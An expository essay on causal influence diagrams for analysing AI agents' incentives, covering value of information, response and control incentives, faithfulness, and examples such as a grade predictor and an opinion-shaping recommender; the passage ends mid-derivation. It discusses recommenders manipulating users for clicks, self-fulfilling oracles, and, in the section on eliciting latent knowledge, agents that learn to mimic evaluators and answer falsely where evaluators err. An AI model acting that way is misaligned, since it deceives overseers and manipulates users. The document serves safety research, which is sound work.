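# How far graph-based guarantees about agent incentives can be trusted

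## Influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what it knows when it decides, what it is trying to achieve, and which features of its surroundings cause which others. Researchers in AI safety use these diagrams to work out an agent's incentives: which variables the agent could gain from observing, which ones a good decision has to react to, and which ones the agent could use its decision to influence. They read these incentives from the arrows alone, without needing to know how strong the effects are or how the agent works inside.

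Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) put a machine learning system in the decision-maker's place and used the diagram to predict what the system would do if it optimised its objective perfectly. More recent work still uses these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), agents built on language models draw a diagram of their own task, act on it, and refine it after each round of interaction.

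How much we can trust a conclusion read from a diagram's arrows depends on exactly what the conclusion means. That meaning depends heavily on several "for every" and "there is some" clauses in the definitions, which are easy to miss.

### From causal models to decision problems

The diagram is based on a structural causal model, the account of cause and effect associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The modeller draws some variables as nodes and omits the rest. Each node V has one noise term, which stands for the omitted influences on it, and one function, which computes V's value from that noise term and V's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The noise terms are random and independent of one another. The functions are deterministic and the arrows never form a loop, so the values of the noise terms determine the value of every node.

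Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives an example with two nodes. A fair coin determines whether a sprinkler S is on or off. The grass H is healthy when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy when it is off, except that a noise term reverses this one time in ten. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but laying healthy turf leaves it at 0.5 because doing so reveals nothing about the sprinkler. Laying turf is an *intervention*, written do(H = 1), which replaces the function for H with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. The arrows are causal in the sense that an intervention on a node can change no other nodes except its descendants. $H_s$ is the value that H would take if an intervention set S to s.

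A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with ordinary nodes for the environment, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for its objective. Utility nodes are real-valued and have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, and the node's parents are what the agent observes before it acts. In older work on influence diagrams, often only the arrows downstream of the decision had to be causal. Everitt and colleagues require the whole graph to be causal, because most of their incentive concepts would otherwise give wrong results.

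The diagram alone doesn't specify the functions or the noise distributions, which are its *parameters*. A diagram together with its parameters makes a structural causal influence model. This model has no function for the decision until the agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes (plus a private noise term, which lets it randomise) to a decision. With the policy in place, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which every probability and expectation has a definite value. A policy is optimal if it maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected sum of the utility nodes. If a gardener chooses the sprinkler setting in Carey's example and gets one unit of utility for healthy grass, the optimal policy is to leave the sprinkler on, which gives an expected utility of 0.9.

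Two decisions may be equally good, so a model can have several optimal policies. The definitions of response and control incentives below therefore refer to *all* optimal policies. The definitions also assume a single decision, which covers supervised learning, bandit problems, and sequential problems if choosing a whole policy is treated as one decision.

### Reading independence from a graph

An observation is worth having only if it carries information about something the agent cares about. *D-separation* is the rule for determining from the graph whether information can flow between two nodes. It is made up of three small patterns.

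- **Chain.** A burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. The call is evidence of a burglar, but to someone who already knows that the alarm rang, the call adds nothing.
- **Fork.** The weather drives both the forecast and the greenness of a lawn. The forecast is evidence about the lawn until one knows the weather itself.
- **Collider.** A burglar and a small earthquake can each set off the alarm. The two are independent at the outset, but once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

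*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a burglar alarm as its example of a causal graph. Knowing the middle node closes the path in a chain or a fork but opens it in a collider. Knowing any descendant of the collider, such as the security company's call, also opens the path.

Longer paths combine these patterns. A path between X and Y is active given a set Z of known variables if every collider on the path is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and no other node on the path is in Z. If no path is active, Z d-separates X from Y, and X and Y are independent given Z for every choice of parameters. If some path is active, X and Y are d-connected given Z, and at least one choice of parameters makes them dependent given Z, though other choices may leave them independent.

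### Value of information

Let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can attain in a model $\mathcal{M}$. To find the value of information of a variable X, compare two versions of the model that differ in one arrow, the information link from X to the decision D:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\to D})-\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\not\to D})$$

A variable's value of information is the difference between the expected utility the agent can achieve with and without observing it, where the agent re-optimises in each case. In Carey's example, a player gets one unit of utility for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. The player can expect 1 after seeing the coin and 0.5 otherwise, so the coin's state has a value of information of 0.5. The definition applies whether or not the agent already observes the variable. It excludes variables downstream of the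 decision D, because a link from one of them back to D would create a cycle.

The graph settles whether this quantity can be positive. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one choice of parameters produces it. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits positive value of information for X exactly when

$$X\not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\}$$

Here $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations, and $\not\perp$ stands for d-connection. The criterion requires X to carry information about a utility that the decision can affect, beyond what the decision and the other observations provide. It is sound, meaning that no parameters produce the incentive if the graph fails the criterion, and complete, meaning that some parameters produce the incentive if the graph meets it.

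In the 2019 paper's worked example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the system cannot measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that software computes from the step count. The step count passes the test through a fork, since physical activity affects both steps and fitness. The distance estimate fails because every path from it to fitness runs through either the recommendation, which counts as known, or the step count, which the system already has. Physical activity also passes, although the system cannot observe it. Everitt and colleagues interpret such results to mean that an agent may try to infer the hidden variable from what it does observe or, where the model only approximates reality, find a way to observe it directly.

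They also describe how to run the test by hand. The reader marks the decision and the other observations, then starts from a utility node downstream of the decision and walks backwards along the arrows, stopping short of marked nodes. The reader may start walking forwards at any unmarked node, and may turn back on reaching a marked node while walking forwards. The test is positive for X if the reader can reach X this way.

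An observation is *requisite* if it passes the test and nonrequisite otherwise. The simplest nonrequisite observation is in a graph Carey uses, O → D → U, where the observation O can affect the utility U only through the decision D. The agent loses nothing by ignoring O and picking the decision with the highest expected utility.

Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations produces the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. This doesn't lower the maximum expected utility, because there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Once the requisite observations are known, a nonrequisite one gives no further information about how good each decision is. So if an optimal policy varies with a nonrequisite observation, one can pick any value of that observation with positive probability and act as if it always had that value, without losing expected utility.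 Other optimal policies may still depend on the nonrequisite observation, for instance by using it to break ties.

### Response incentives

Value of information concerns what the agent would gain by knowing something. A *response incentive* concerns what its decision depends on, however indirectly. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one setting ε of the noise terms. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ responds to it:

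$$\forall \pi^*\ \exists\, x,\varepsilon:\quad D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)$$

The agent chooses its policy before the intervention and cannot revise it afterwards. The question is whether that policy gives a different output when X changes.

The diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D. This means that a change in X must reach the agent through an observation worth using. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after looking at the forecast and noticing whether the newspaper has come. His decision responds to the forecast and to the weather behind it. It need not respond to the newspaper, which he sees but has no use for, and it cannot respond to the groundwater level, which affects nothing he observes.

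Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example so that an AI system reacts to its shutdown button. In questions of fairness, it is usually undesirable. A decision is counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, if it would have changed had the person's attribute been different. Everitt and colleagues (2021) proved that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive if and only if every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. If there is no such incentive, at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair, though others may not be.

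### Instrumental control incentives

A variable has positive *value of control* if the agent could raise its maximum expected utility by choosing that variable's function itself, even if the agent's decision cannot affect the variable. Mr Jones would like to control the weather, for example, but we can infer little from this about what he will do with his sprinkler. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an *instrumental control incentive*, which applies only to variables the agent can control through its decision.

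The definition needs one more piece of notation. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed as it was everywhere else. The alternative decision reaches utility through X and by no other route. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, this substitution makes a difference to expected utility:

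$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}-\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]\neq 0$$

The symbol $\mathbf{pa}^D$ denotes a decision context, which is one set of values for the observations. Versions of the definition handle it slightly differently. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) requires that for every optimal policy there be some context of positive probability and some alternative d for which this expected difference is nonzero. The 2021 paper fixes the context first and leaves the choice of d implicit. The graphical criterion is the same in both.

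For example, suppose a recommender can show neutral posts (D = 0) or polarising ones (D = 1), the user's opinion O equals D, and the expected number of clicks is 0.3 + 0.1D + 0.4O. The only optimal policy is to show polarising posts, which gives 0.8 expected clicks. If the recommender still showed polarising posts but the user had the opinion that neutral posts would have produced (O = 0), expected clicks would fall to 0.4. Because the two values differ, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

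The Working Group's post explains the same idea using two copies of the decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts through everything else. If the first copy affects utility, there is an incentive to control X. A policy may change X drastically and predictably as a side effect, but there is no incentive to control X if nothing in the objective depends on it.

The graphical test is the easiest of the three. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, D ⇢ X ⇢ U. The test doesn't use d-separation, because influence travels only forwards along arrows. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, earlier papers used "control incentive" for instrumental control incentive, "observation incentive" for value of information, and "intervention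 incentive" for value of control.

### A grade predictor and a content recommender

Everitt and colleagues (2021) carry two hypothetical systems through their paper, and later work keeps returning to them.

The first predicts applicants' university grades. Its decision is the predicted grade, its utility is accuracy, and it observes each applicant's high school and gender. By assumption, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, education influences the grade, and gender influences none of these.

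The second system chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. It observes a model of the user's opinions, built from the opinions the user held at the start. The posts affect clicks directly. They also change the user's opinions, and these influenced opinions affect clicks.

The three criteria give the following results for the two graphs, where "yes" means that the graph admits the incentive and "no" means that it rules the incentive out.

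| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grade predictor* | | | |
| Gender | no | no | no |
| Race | no | yes | no |
| High school | yes | yes | no |
| Quality of education | yes | no | no |
| *Content recommender* | | | |
| Original opinions | yes | yes | no |
| Model of opinions | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | not defined | no | yes |

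One path from gender to accuracy runs through the predicted grade. The predicted grade is the decision and counts as known, so this chain is closed. Another path runs from gender into the predicted grade, backwards to the high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point. But the high school is a fork on the same path, and because it is also known, it closes the path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction drops its information link. The high school keeps its link because its path through education and grade to accuracy is open. The graph thus allows an incentive to use the high school but rules out any incentive to use gender.

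The predictor does not observe race, and observing it would not improve the predictions, because race adds no information about the grade once the high school is known. Yet the path from race to high school to predicted grade remains in the minimal reduction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. It is therefore possible that every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair. An auditor who checked only which variables would improve the predictions if observed would miss this.

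As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose removing the predictor's access to the high school. This leaves no directed path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. But the value of information for race rises, because race now carries information about the grade that the predictor cannot get elsewhere. A system that happened to find a proxy for race would therefore benefit from using it.

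In the recommender, the path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, so the system may try to change what users think as a means to more clicks. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would favour posts that stir up strong emotions. The system has no such incentive to control the user's original opinions, because its choice of posts cannot affect them.

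The diagram suggests changing the objective rather than forbidding particular kinds of posts. The designers could reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The posts would still change opinions, but no arrow would lead from the changed opinions to the reward. This breaks the directed path and so removes the incentive to control opinion. The system would still have an incentive to control *predicted* clicks, which the designers want because it makes the system show posts the user would like.

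The fix works only if the predictions describe the user as they were before the system influenced them, unaffected by posts they have already read. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model on how each post would fare if the user saw it on its own. The redrawn diagram is based on the assumption that the click model meets this condition, but whether a real one does is an empirical question.

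### Why designers want such readings

These verdicts required only the graph's structure, not numerical estimates of how much schools differ or how far a post can shift an opinion. Nobody could make such estimates for a system that is still being designed, but its structure is often easier to work out. The designer chooses what the system will observe and optimise, and the 2019 paper argues that one can often guess the rest of the graph with some confidence. When one can't, the analysis is quick enough to repeat on several candidate graphs. PyCID, a free Python library, automates the checks.

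Reading incentives from a diagram also doesn't require examining the agent's internals. Carey and colleagues compare it to predicting that a chess program will try to capture its opponent's queen, which requires no knowledge of the code, only the assumption that the program is "smart enough" to do what helps it win. This is very convenient for large neural networks, whose internal workings are hard to interpret. But it also makes the conclusions depend heavily on the assumption of competence, since the theorems are about optimal policies and a trained system's policy is at best close to optimal.

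The most practical use of influence diagrams is to compare designs before anyone builds them. The 2019 paper considers a question-answering system that earns reward when its answers prove correct. If people act on the answers, the diagram has a path from answer to world to reward, and the system could earn reward by making self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle, in which a biased coin is tossed for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system is rewarded based on how it compares with the truth once that is known. The diagram for heads has no arrow into the reward, and the diagram for tails has no arrow from the answer to the world. Neither has a path by which the system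 could gain reward by changing the world, and one can see this without knowing how persuasive its answers are.

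## What the theorems prove, and for which parameters

A graph can prove that an agent lacks a certain kind of incentive, but not that the agent has one. The criteria are sound, so when they rule out an incentive, it is absent for every choice of parameters, including those of the real system. They are also complete, but this only means that when they allow an incentive, at least one choice of parameters produces it. Those parameters may belong to a different system with the same graph.

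The definitions also contain an "every" and a "some" that concern policies instead of parameters, so a "no" means something different for each incentive.

| Incentive on X | If the graph rules it out | If the graph admits it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | For all parameters, observing X adds nothing to the best attainable expected utility | For some parameters, it adds something |
| Response incentive | For all parameters, at least one optimal policy does not respond to X | For some parameters, every optimal policy responds to X |
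| Instrumental control incentive | For all parameters and all policies, the decision has no effect on utility through X | For some parameters, that effect matters under every optimal policy |

The "no" for response incentives is the weakest of the three, because it means only that some optimal policy does not respond to X. Other optimal policies may still respond to it, for instance to break ties.

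### Why a missing path rules out control

Everitt and colleagues prove soundness for instrumental control incentives in a few lines. If no directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility node, then either D has no path to X, or X has no path to any utility node. The argument from there covers any parameters, any policy and any setting ε of the noise terms.

If D has no path to X, changing the decision to d does not change X, because each node's value depends only on its parents and its own noise. So $X_d(\varepsilon)=X(\varepsilon)$, and giving X "the value it would have had under d" has no effect. In the recommender example, this is true of the user's original opinions.

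If X has no path to a utility node, d may well change X, but the value of X does not affect utility. This is true of the influenced opinions once the designers reward predicted clicks instead of actual ones.

In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon)=\mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every ε. Two quantities that are equal in every setting have equal averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,]$$

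and there is no incentive. The argument never requires π to be optimal, so a poorly trained recommender cannot earn predicted clicks by changing opinions either, although it may still change them. Nor does the argument use any probabilities, so it would survive noise terms that depend on one another. The guarantees about information are more fragile, because they rest on d-separation.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues pick a path D ⇢ X ⇢ U, make each node on it copy the one before, and set all other variables to zero. The only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1, and replacing X with its value under D = 0 lowers utility to 0. This proves that *some* parameters produce the incentive, but few real systems consist of perfect copies and constants.

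### Why dependence is not enough for value

The value of information criterion uses d-connection, and d-connected variables are dependent for at least one choice of parameters. This dependence alone doesn't prove that the criterion is complete, because an observation can carry information about utility without helping the agent make a better decision.

Suppose X is a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1. The agent sees X and then chooses D to be 0 or 1, and both X and D have arrows into U. X passes the graphical test. But if U = D + X, the agent should choose D = 1 whatever X is, so seeing X helps it predict its utility but doesn't change its best choice. The agent also gains nothing from seeing X if U = D + XN, where N is +1 or −1 with equal probability, because X then affects how widely utility varies but not its expected value.

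An earlier completeness proof by Nielsen and Jensen (1999) failed because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it showed that utility depends on X and assumed that X was therefore worth observing. A correct proof has to construct a model in which observing X changes the best decision. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) describe the construction using random bits in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*.

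The construction needs a *control path*, which is a directed path from D to a utility node U, and an *info path*, which connects X to U and is active given the decision and the other observations. If the info path has no collider, one node on it generates a random bit, and the other nodes copy the bit along the path to X and to U. Utility is 1 if the decision matches the bit and 0 otherwise. This is the coin-guessing game again, so X has a value of information of 0.5.

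Colliders make this harder, because a bit cannot be copied through one. Suppose the info path is X ← S → C ← T → U, and the agent also observes the collider C. S and T are independent random bits, X copies S, and C is 0 if S and T are equal and 1 if they differ. The agent scores 1 if its decision matches T and 0 otherwise. Neither X nor C alone helps the agent predict T, but together they determine it. The value of information of X is again 0.5, and the same construction works for any number of colliders.

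Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive that the graph admits actually occurs, and suggests that the answer might resemble a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek. Under that theorem, d-connected variables are dependent in *almost all* models, meaning all but a set of zero volume. A result that strong is impossible for value of information. In the coin example, suppose the expected utilities of the four combinations of X and D are independent draws from the same continuous range. For each side of the coin, D = 1 is then the better decision with probability one half, so the same decision is best for both sides half the time. Value of information is therefore zero in half of the parameter space, and in most of these cases it would stay zero after a small change in the numbers.

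### Which errors a correct graph allows

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false assurance* is a verdict of "no incentive" when there is one. A *false alarm* is a verdict of "possible incentive" when the actual parameters produce none.

If the graph is correct and the agent meets the theorems' assumptions, a "no" holds for every choice of parameters, including the actual one. A false assurance therefore requires a wrong graph, such as one with a missing arrow, or an agent that doesn't meet the assumptions. A "yes" holds for at least one choice of parameters, but perhaps not the actual one, so it can be a false alarm. An incentive that the graph allows may be small or absent because two effects cancel, because an effect is very weak, or because one decision is best whatever the agent observes, as in the coin example.

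Cancellation can still cause errors earlier, when someone draws the graph. If a modeller infers the arrows from data, two effects that cancel may look like no effect, leading the modeller to leave out arrows that should be there. The theorems' conclusions are then correct for a graph that doesn't match the real system.

The asymmetry is convenient when the incentive is unwelcome, as with manipulating users, but inconvenient when designers want the incentive. Suppose they want a system to respond to corrective instructions from its overseer. If no path leads from the instruction to the decision through an observation worth using, some optimal policies ignore the instruction, as Carey and colleagues observe, so the graph can expose a bad design. But if there is such a path, it shows only that some parameters would make every optimal policy respond. When safety depends on an incentive being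 present, the dangerous error is therefore a false alarm, in which the graph permits an incentive that the system's actual parameters don't produce.

### What the theorems assume

The main assumptions are an optimal policy, a single decision, independent noise terms and a fixed causal structure.

The assumption that the agent acts optimally matters most for the results about information. The graph for the grade predictor rules out any incentive to use gender, but an imperfectly trained predictor may use it anyway. The soundness result for control doesn't need this assumption, since it covers every policy.

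Independent noise means that the diagram leaves out no common cause of two variables. In the calorie example, the distance estimate had no value because software computed it from the step count alone. But if the modeller had left out the hilliness of the user's neighbourhood, and hilliness affected both the error in that estimate and the user's fitness, the estimate would carry information that the step count lacks. The conclusion that it has no value could then be false.

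A fixed structure means that the same arrows apply in every situation. The counterfactual oracle fits this assumption poorly because it needs one diagram for heads and another for tails. Carey suggests that some environments are better described by a tree of possible events, where earlier events can change what causes what. The original graph may also be incomplete if another player can observe an agent's policy and respond strategically, because the two policies may then influence each other in ways the graph does not show. An incentive could therefore exist even though the single-agent criterion rules it out.

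Even if a graph's arrows are accurate, whether it admits an incentive can depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state of the environment lies on a path from decision to utility, so the graph admits an incentive to control that state. If the agent is only the component that picks the action, its utility is the estimate, which does not depend on the state that actually follows. The graph then admits no such incentive, although the physical system is the same and its effects on the next state may be just as finely tuned to reward.

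### Several decisions

Many AI systems make a series of decisions, and the incentives at one can depend on what the agent does at another. Carey gives the example of a lock with the combination 9–9. If the agent sets the first digit to 9, it has an incentive to control the second, but if it sets the first to 8, it has no such incentive because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

For response and control incentives, soundness extends easily to graphs with several decisions. Carey picks one decision, treats the others as ordinary nodes, and applies the single-decision criterion. The agent's rules at the other decisions are then one choice of parameters for those nodes, and soundness holds for every choice.

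Completeness is harder to establish. Suppose an agent makes a decision D and then a decision D′, both of which affect utility. Whatever the parameters, the agent gains nothing by remembering D when it chooses D′, because it can settle on the best value of D in advance. The usual test wrongly indicates that D is worth remembering.

Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete criterion for diagrams with several decisions. It applies to *soluble* diagrams, in which the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed at earlier ones. To state this formally, add to each decision $D^i$ a parent $\Pi^i$ that stands for the rule used there. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that, for every i,

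$$\Pi^{<i}\perp \mathbf{U}(D^i)\mid \mathbf{Fa}(D^i)$$

Here $\Pi^{<i}$ is the set of earlier rules, $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of $D^i$, and $\mathbf{Fa}(D^i)$ consists of $D^i$ and its observations. An agent satisfies this condition if it remembers everything or forgets only what it no longer needs.

Applying the criterion means removing nonrequisite information links one at a time until none are left. Removing one link can make another nonrequisite, but the order of removal does not affect the result. A link from an ordinary node X to a decision can have positive value exactly when it survives this process. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved soundness in 2000, and the 2022 paper added completeness.

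The matching game from the single-decision proof is not enough when there are later decisions. If D can affect utility only through a later decision D′, and D′ can match X without help, then D has no need to observe X. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a second game, in which D′ must name a position in a string of random bits and state the bit at that position. D′ observes only the bit that D selects. To be sure of answering correctly, D′ has to name that bit's position, which reveals D's choice, so utility can depend on whether D matched X. With both games, the agent can expect a utility of 2 if D observes X and less than 2 if it doesn't. For longer series of decisions, the proof nests such games in a tree.

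The paper applies the criterion to an AI system that receives suggested actions from a human, and concludes that the suggestions have positive value of information for some parameters. This makes precise an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from human orders. The theorem does not cover the value of remembering past decisions, and the paper leaves response and control incentives to future work.

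In an *insoluble* diagram, the best rule for one decision depends on the rule at another, whatever order they are taken in. In a small example from Carey and colleagues, the agent observes a random bit when making the first decision and only the first decision when making the second. Utility is 1 if the second decision matches the bit. The second decision should therefore copy the first if the first copies the bit, and reverse it if the first reverses the bit. The agent can score 1 with the link between the decisions, but can expect only 0.5 without it.

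Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion covers insoluble diagrams and is sound, but nobody has shown that it is complete. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary by showing that, in a wide class of graphs that violate it, some parameters make the observation valuable. Nobody has shown whether the other conditions are necessary, so a "yes" for an insoluble diagram might be wrong under all parameters.

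*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) models forgetful agents with a different formalism, explicit decision trees in which an agent may reach the same state of knowledge more than once. It defines the value of information as a ratio instead of a difference. In its example of a buyer who can't tell a good car from a lemon, the value of perfect information is 2, because buying the good car and declining the lemon require different actions.

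### What the 2026 impossibility theorem quantifies over

The difference between "every" and "some" matters just as much in newer theorems built on these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns an AI system that answers questions about variables its developers cannot observe. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An honest agent reports what it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* reports what the evaluator would believe. For example, a system trained to label code as correct or incorrect might learn to predict the label a human engineer would give, even for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

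The main theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but makes some elsewhere. The training strategy must also be *indifferent* between all agents that behave optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, training may produce any of them. Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator.

The proof compares two objectives, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, the same policies are optimal for both. An agent that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore optimal in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. That agent gives false answers once the evaluator makes mistakes.

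The theorem covers every indifferent training strategy, but it shows only that each one might produce a dishonest agent. No such strategy can therefore guarantee an honest agent, though the theorem does not establish how likely dishonesty is. The theorem does not apply to a strategy that favours honest agents on other grounds, perhaps by examining their internals, because such a strategy is not indifferent.

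A related theorem in the same paper has a stronger conclusion but narrower conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then *every* optimal agent is dishonest. This holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node, if the best policy depends on the state of the environment and no variable lies between the decision and utility. The last condition excludes the original content recommender, whose posts affect clicks partly by changing the user's opinions.

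## When effects cancel exactly

A causal graph can guarantee that two variables are independent, but not that they are dependent. Two paths between them may carry effects of equal size and opposite sign, which cancel and make the variables look unrelated. Researchers who infer causes from data face the same problem and commonly assume it does not arise.

This assumption, *faithfulness*, is the converse of the rule behind d-separation. The rule itself, the *global Markov property*, holds for every Bayesian network, meaning a directed acyclic graph in which each node has a probability distribution conditional on its parents. Faithfulness adds that if X and Y are d-connected given Z, they are dependent given Z. With subscript G for the graph and P for the distribution, the two conditions are

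$$\text{Markov:}\quad X\perp_G Y\mid Z\ \Rightarrow\ X\perp_P Y\mid Z$$

$$\text{Faithful:}\quad X\not\perp_G Y\mid Z\ \Rightarrow\ X\not\perp_P Y\mid Z$$

Faithfulness roughly requires every independence to follow from the causal structure and not just from particular parameter values. Whether it holds depends on the parameters, whereas the Markov property is a theorem. In *The three faces of faithfulness*, Zhang and Spirtes (2015) call faithfulness the most controversial assumption in their framework for causal inference.

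The criterion for value of information tests whether variables are d-connected. In some models, d-connected variables are still independent, so these models are an obvious place to look for false alarms.

### How a model becomes unfaithful

Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, give three sources of unfaithfulness: cancelling paths, constant variables and deterministic relations.

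Their example of cancelling paths is a window in a heated room. Opening the window (A) lets in cold air, but it also makes the thermostat turn up the heating (B), and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold. The room temperature (C) is then independent of the window, although two paths connect them. In a linear model, let $\beta_{AC}$ be the direct effect of the window on the temperature, $\beta_{AB}$ its effect on the heating, and $\beta_{BC}$ the effect of the heating on the temperature. The total effect of the window is $\beta_{AC}+\beta_{AB}\beta_{BC}$, which is zero when $\beta_{AC}=-\beta_{AB}\beta_{BC}$. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the 1993 book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, describes the same kind of cancellation between two indirect routes, A → B → D and A → C → D, where the products of the coefficients along each route sum to zero.

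A variable that is constant can't carry information, even if the graph has an open path through it. The content recommender's only optimal policy was to show polarising posts every time. Posts and clicks would therefore be independent in its logs despite the arrows leading from one to the other, which makes the distribution unfaithful to the graph. The recommender still has a control incentive on the user's opinion, because that incentive is defined by what would have happened under a decision the recommender never takes.

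Deterministic relations can make variables independent even when they are d-connected in the graph. Suppose a hidden cause H affects both A and C, and B is an exact copy of H. A and C are d-connected given B, because H is not among the known variables. But anyone who knows B also knows H, so A and C are independent given B. Something similar can happen in the calorie example if the software estimates distance by multiplying the steps by a fixed stride length. A system given the distance can then calculate the steps exactly, so the step count adds no information, even though it passes the graphical test.

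Cancellation is more dangerous when someone learns the graph from data. In the window example, an algorithm that tests for independences would find that window and temperature are independent, but become dependent given the heating. If there are no hidden common causes, the only graph faithful to these findings is window → heating ← temperature. This graph lacks the arrow from window to temperature and reverses the arrow from heating to temperature. If the thermostat were the agent and its goal were a comfortable room, the learned graph would rule out any incentive to control the temperature.

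### An observation whose value cancels

To illustrate how cancellation affects the value of information, suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the decision D is also −1 or 1, and W is a copy of X that the agent does not observe. Utility is

$$U=D(aX+bW)$$

For example, D could be the decision to buy or sell a share, X news about demand, and W the reaction of rival firms to that news. X has an arrow into U and also reaches U through W, so it passes the graphical test.

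Since W = X, utility equals (a + b)DX. An agent that sees X can match the sign of D to the sign of (a + b)X and get |a + b|. An agent that doesn't see X has an expected utility of 0 whichever decision it takes. The value of information of X is therefore |a + b|. If a = 1 and b = −1, this value is zero and the graph's result is a false positive. If b is −0.9 instead, the value is 0.1.

The value of X can vanish even when utility varies, unlike in this example, where exact cancellation makes utility always zero. Suppose W differs from X one time in ten, so that its average given X is 0.8X, and let a = 0.8 and b = −1. The two effects of X on expected utility again cancel, so X has no value. But utility now ranges from −1.8 to 1.8, and an agent that saw W could achieve an expected utility of 0.36. X and U also remain dependent given D, because X affects which utilities are possible.

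### Routes through a variable and around it

Control incentives can also cancel, but the result depends on where the two routes separate.

Suppose the recommender's designers subtract a penalty for complaints, and polarised users complain. With posts D, opinion O and complaints C, let expected reward be

$$0.3+0.1D+0.4O-0.4C,\qquad C=O=D$$

Polarising posts (D = 1) earn 0.4 and neutral ones (D = 0) earn 0.3, so the recommender should still show polarising posts. To test for a control incentive on opinion, we keep D = 1 but give the user the opinion that neutral posts would have produced. Complaints fall along with the opinion, so reward stays at 0.4. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the graph admits one.

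This does not protect the user, because the recommender still polarises opinions as a side effect of choosing polarising posts, which directly earn an extra 0.1. A control incentive on complaints also remains, because reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 if complaints alone took the value they would have had under neutral posts.

In the second case, one route runs through X and the other around it. Let D be 0 or 1, let X and Y both copy D, and let U = X − Y. Utility is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent is indifferent and every policy is optimal. Now replace X with the value it would have had under an alternative decision d, and leave Y as the actual decision made it. Expected utility becomes

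$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\,]=d-\mathbb{E}[D]$$

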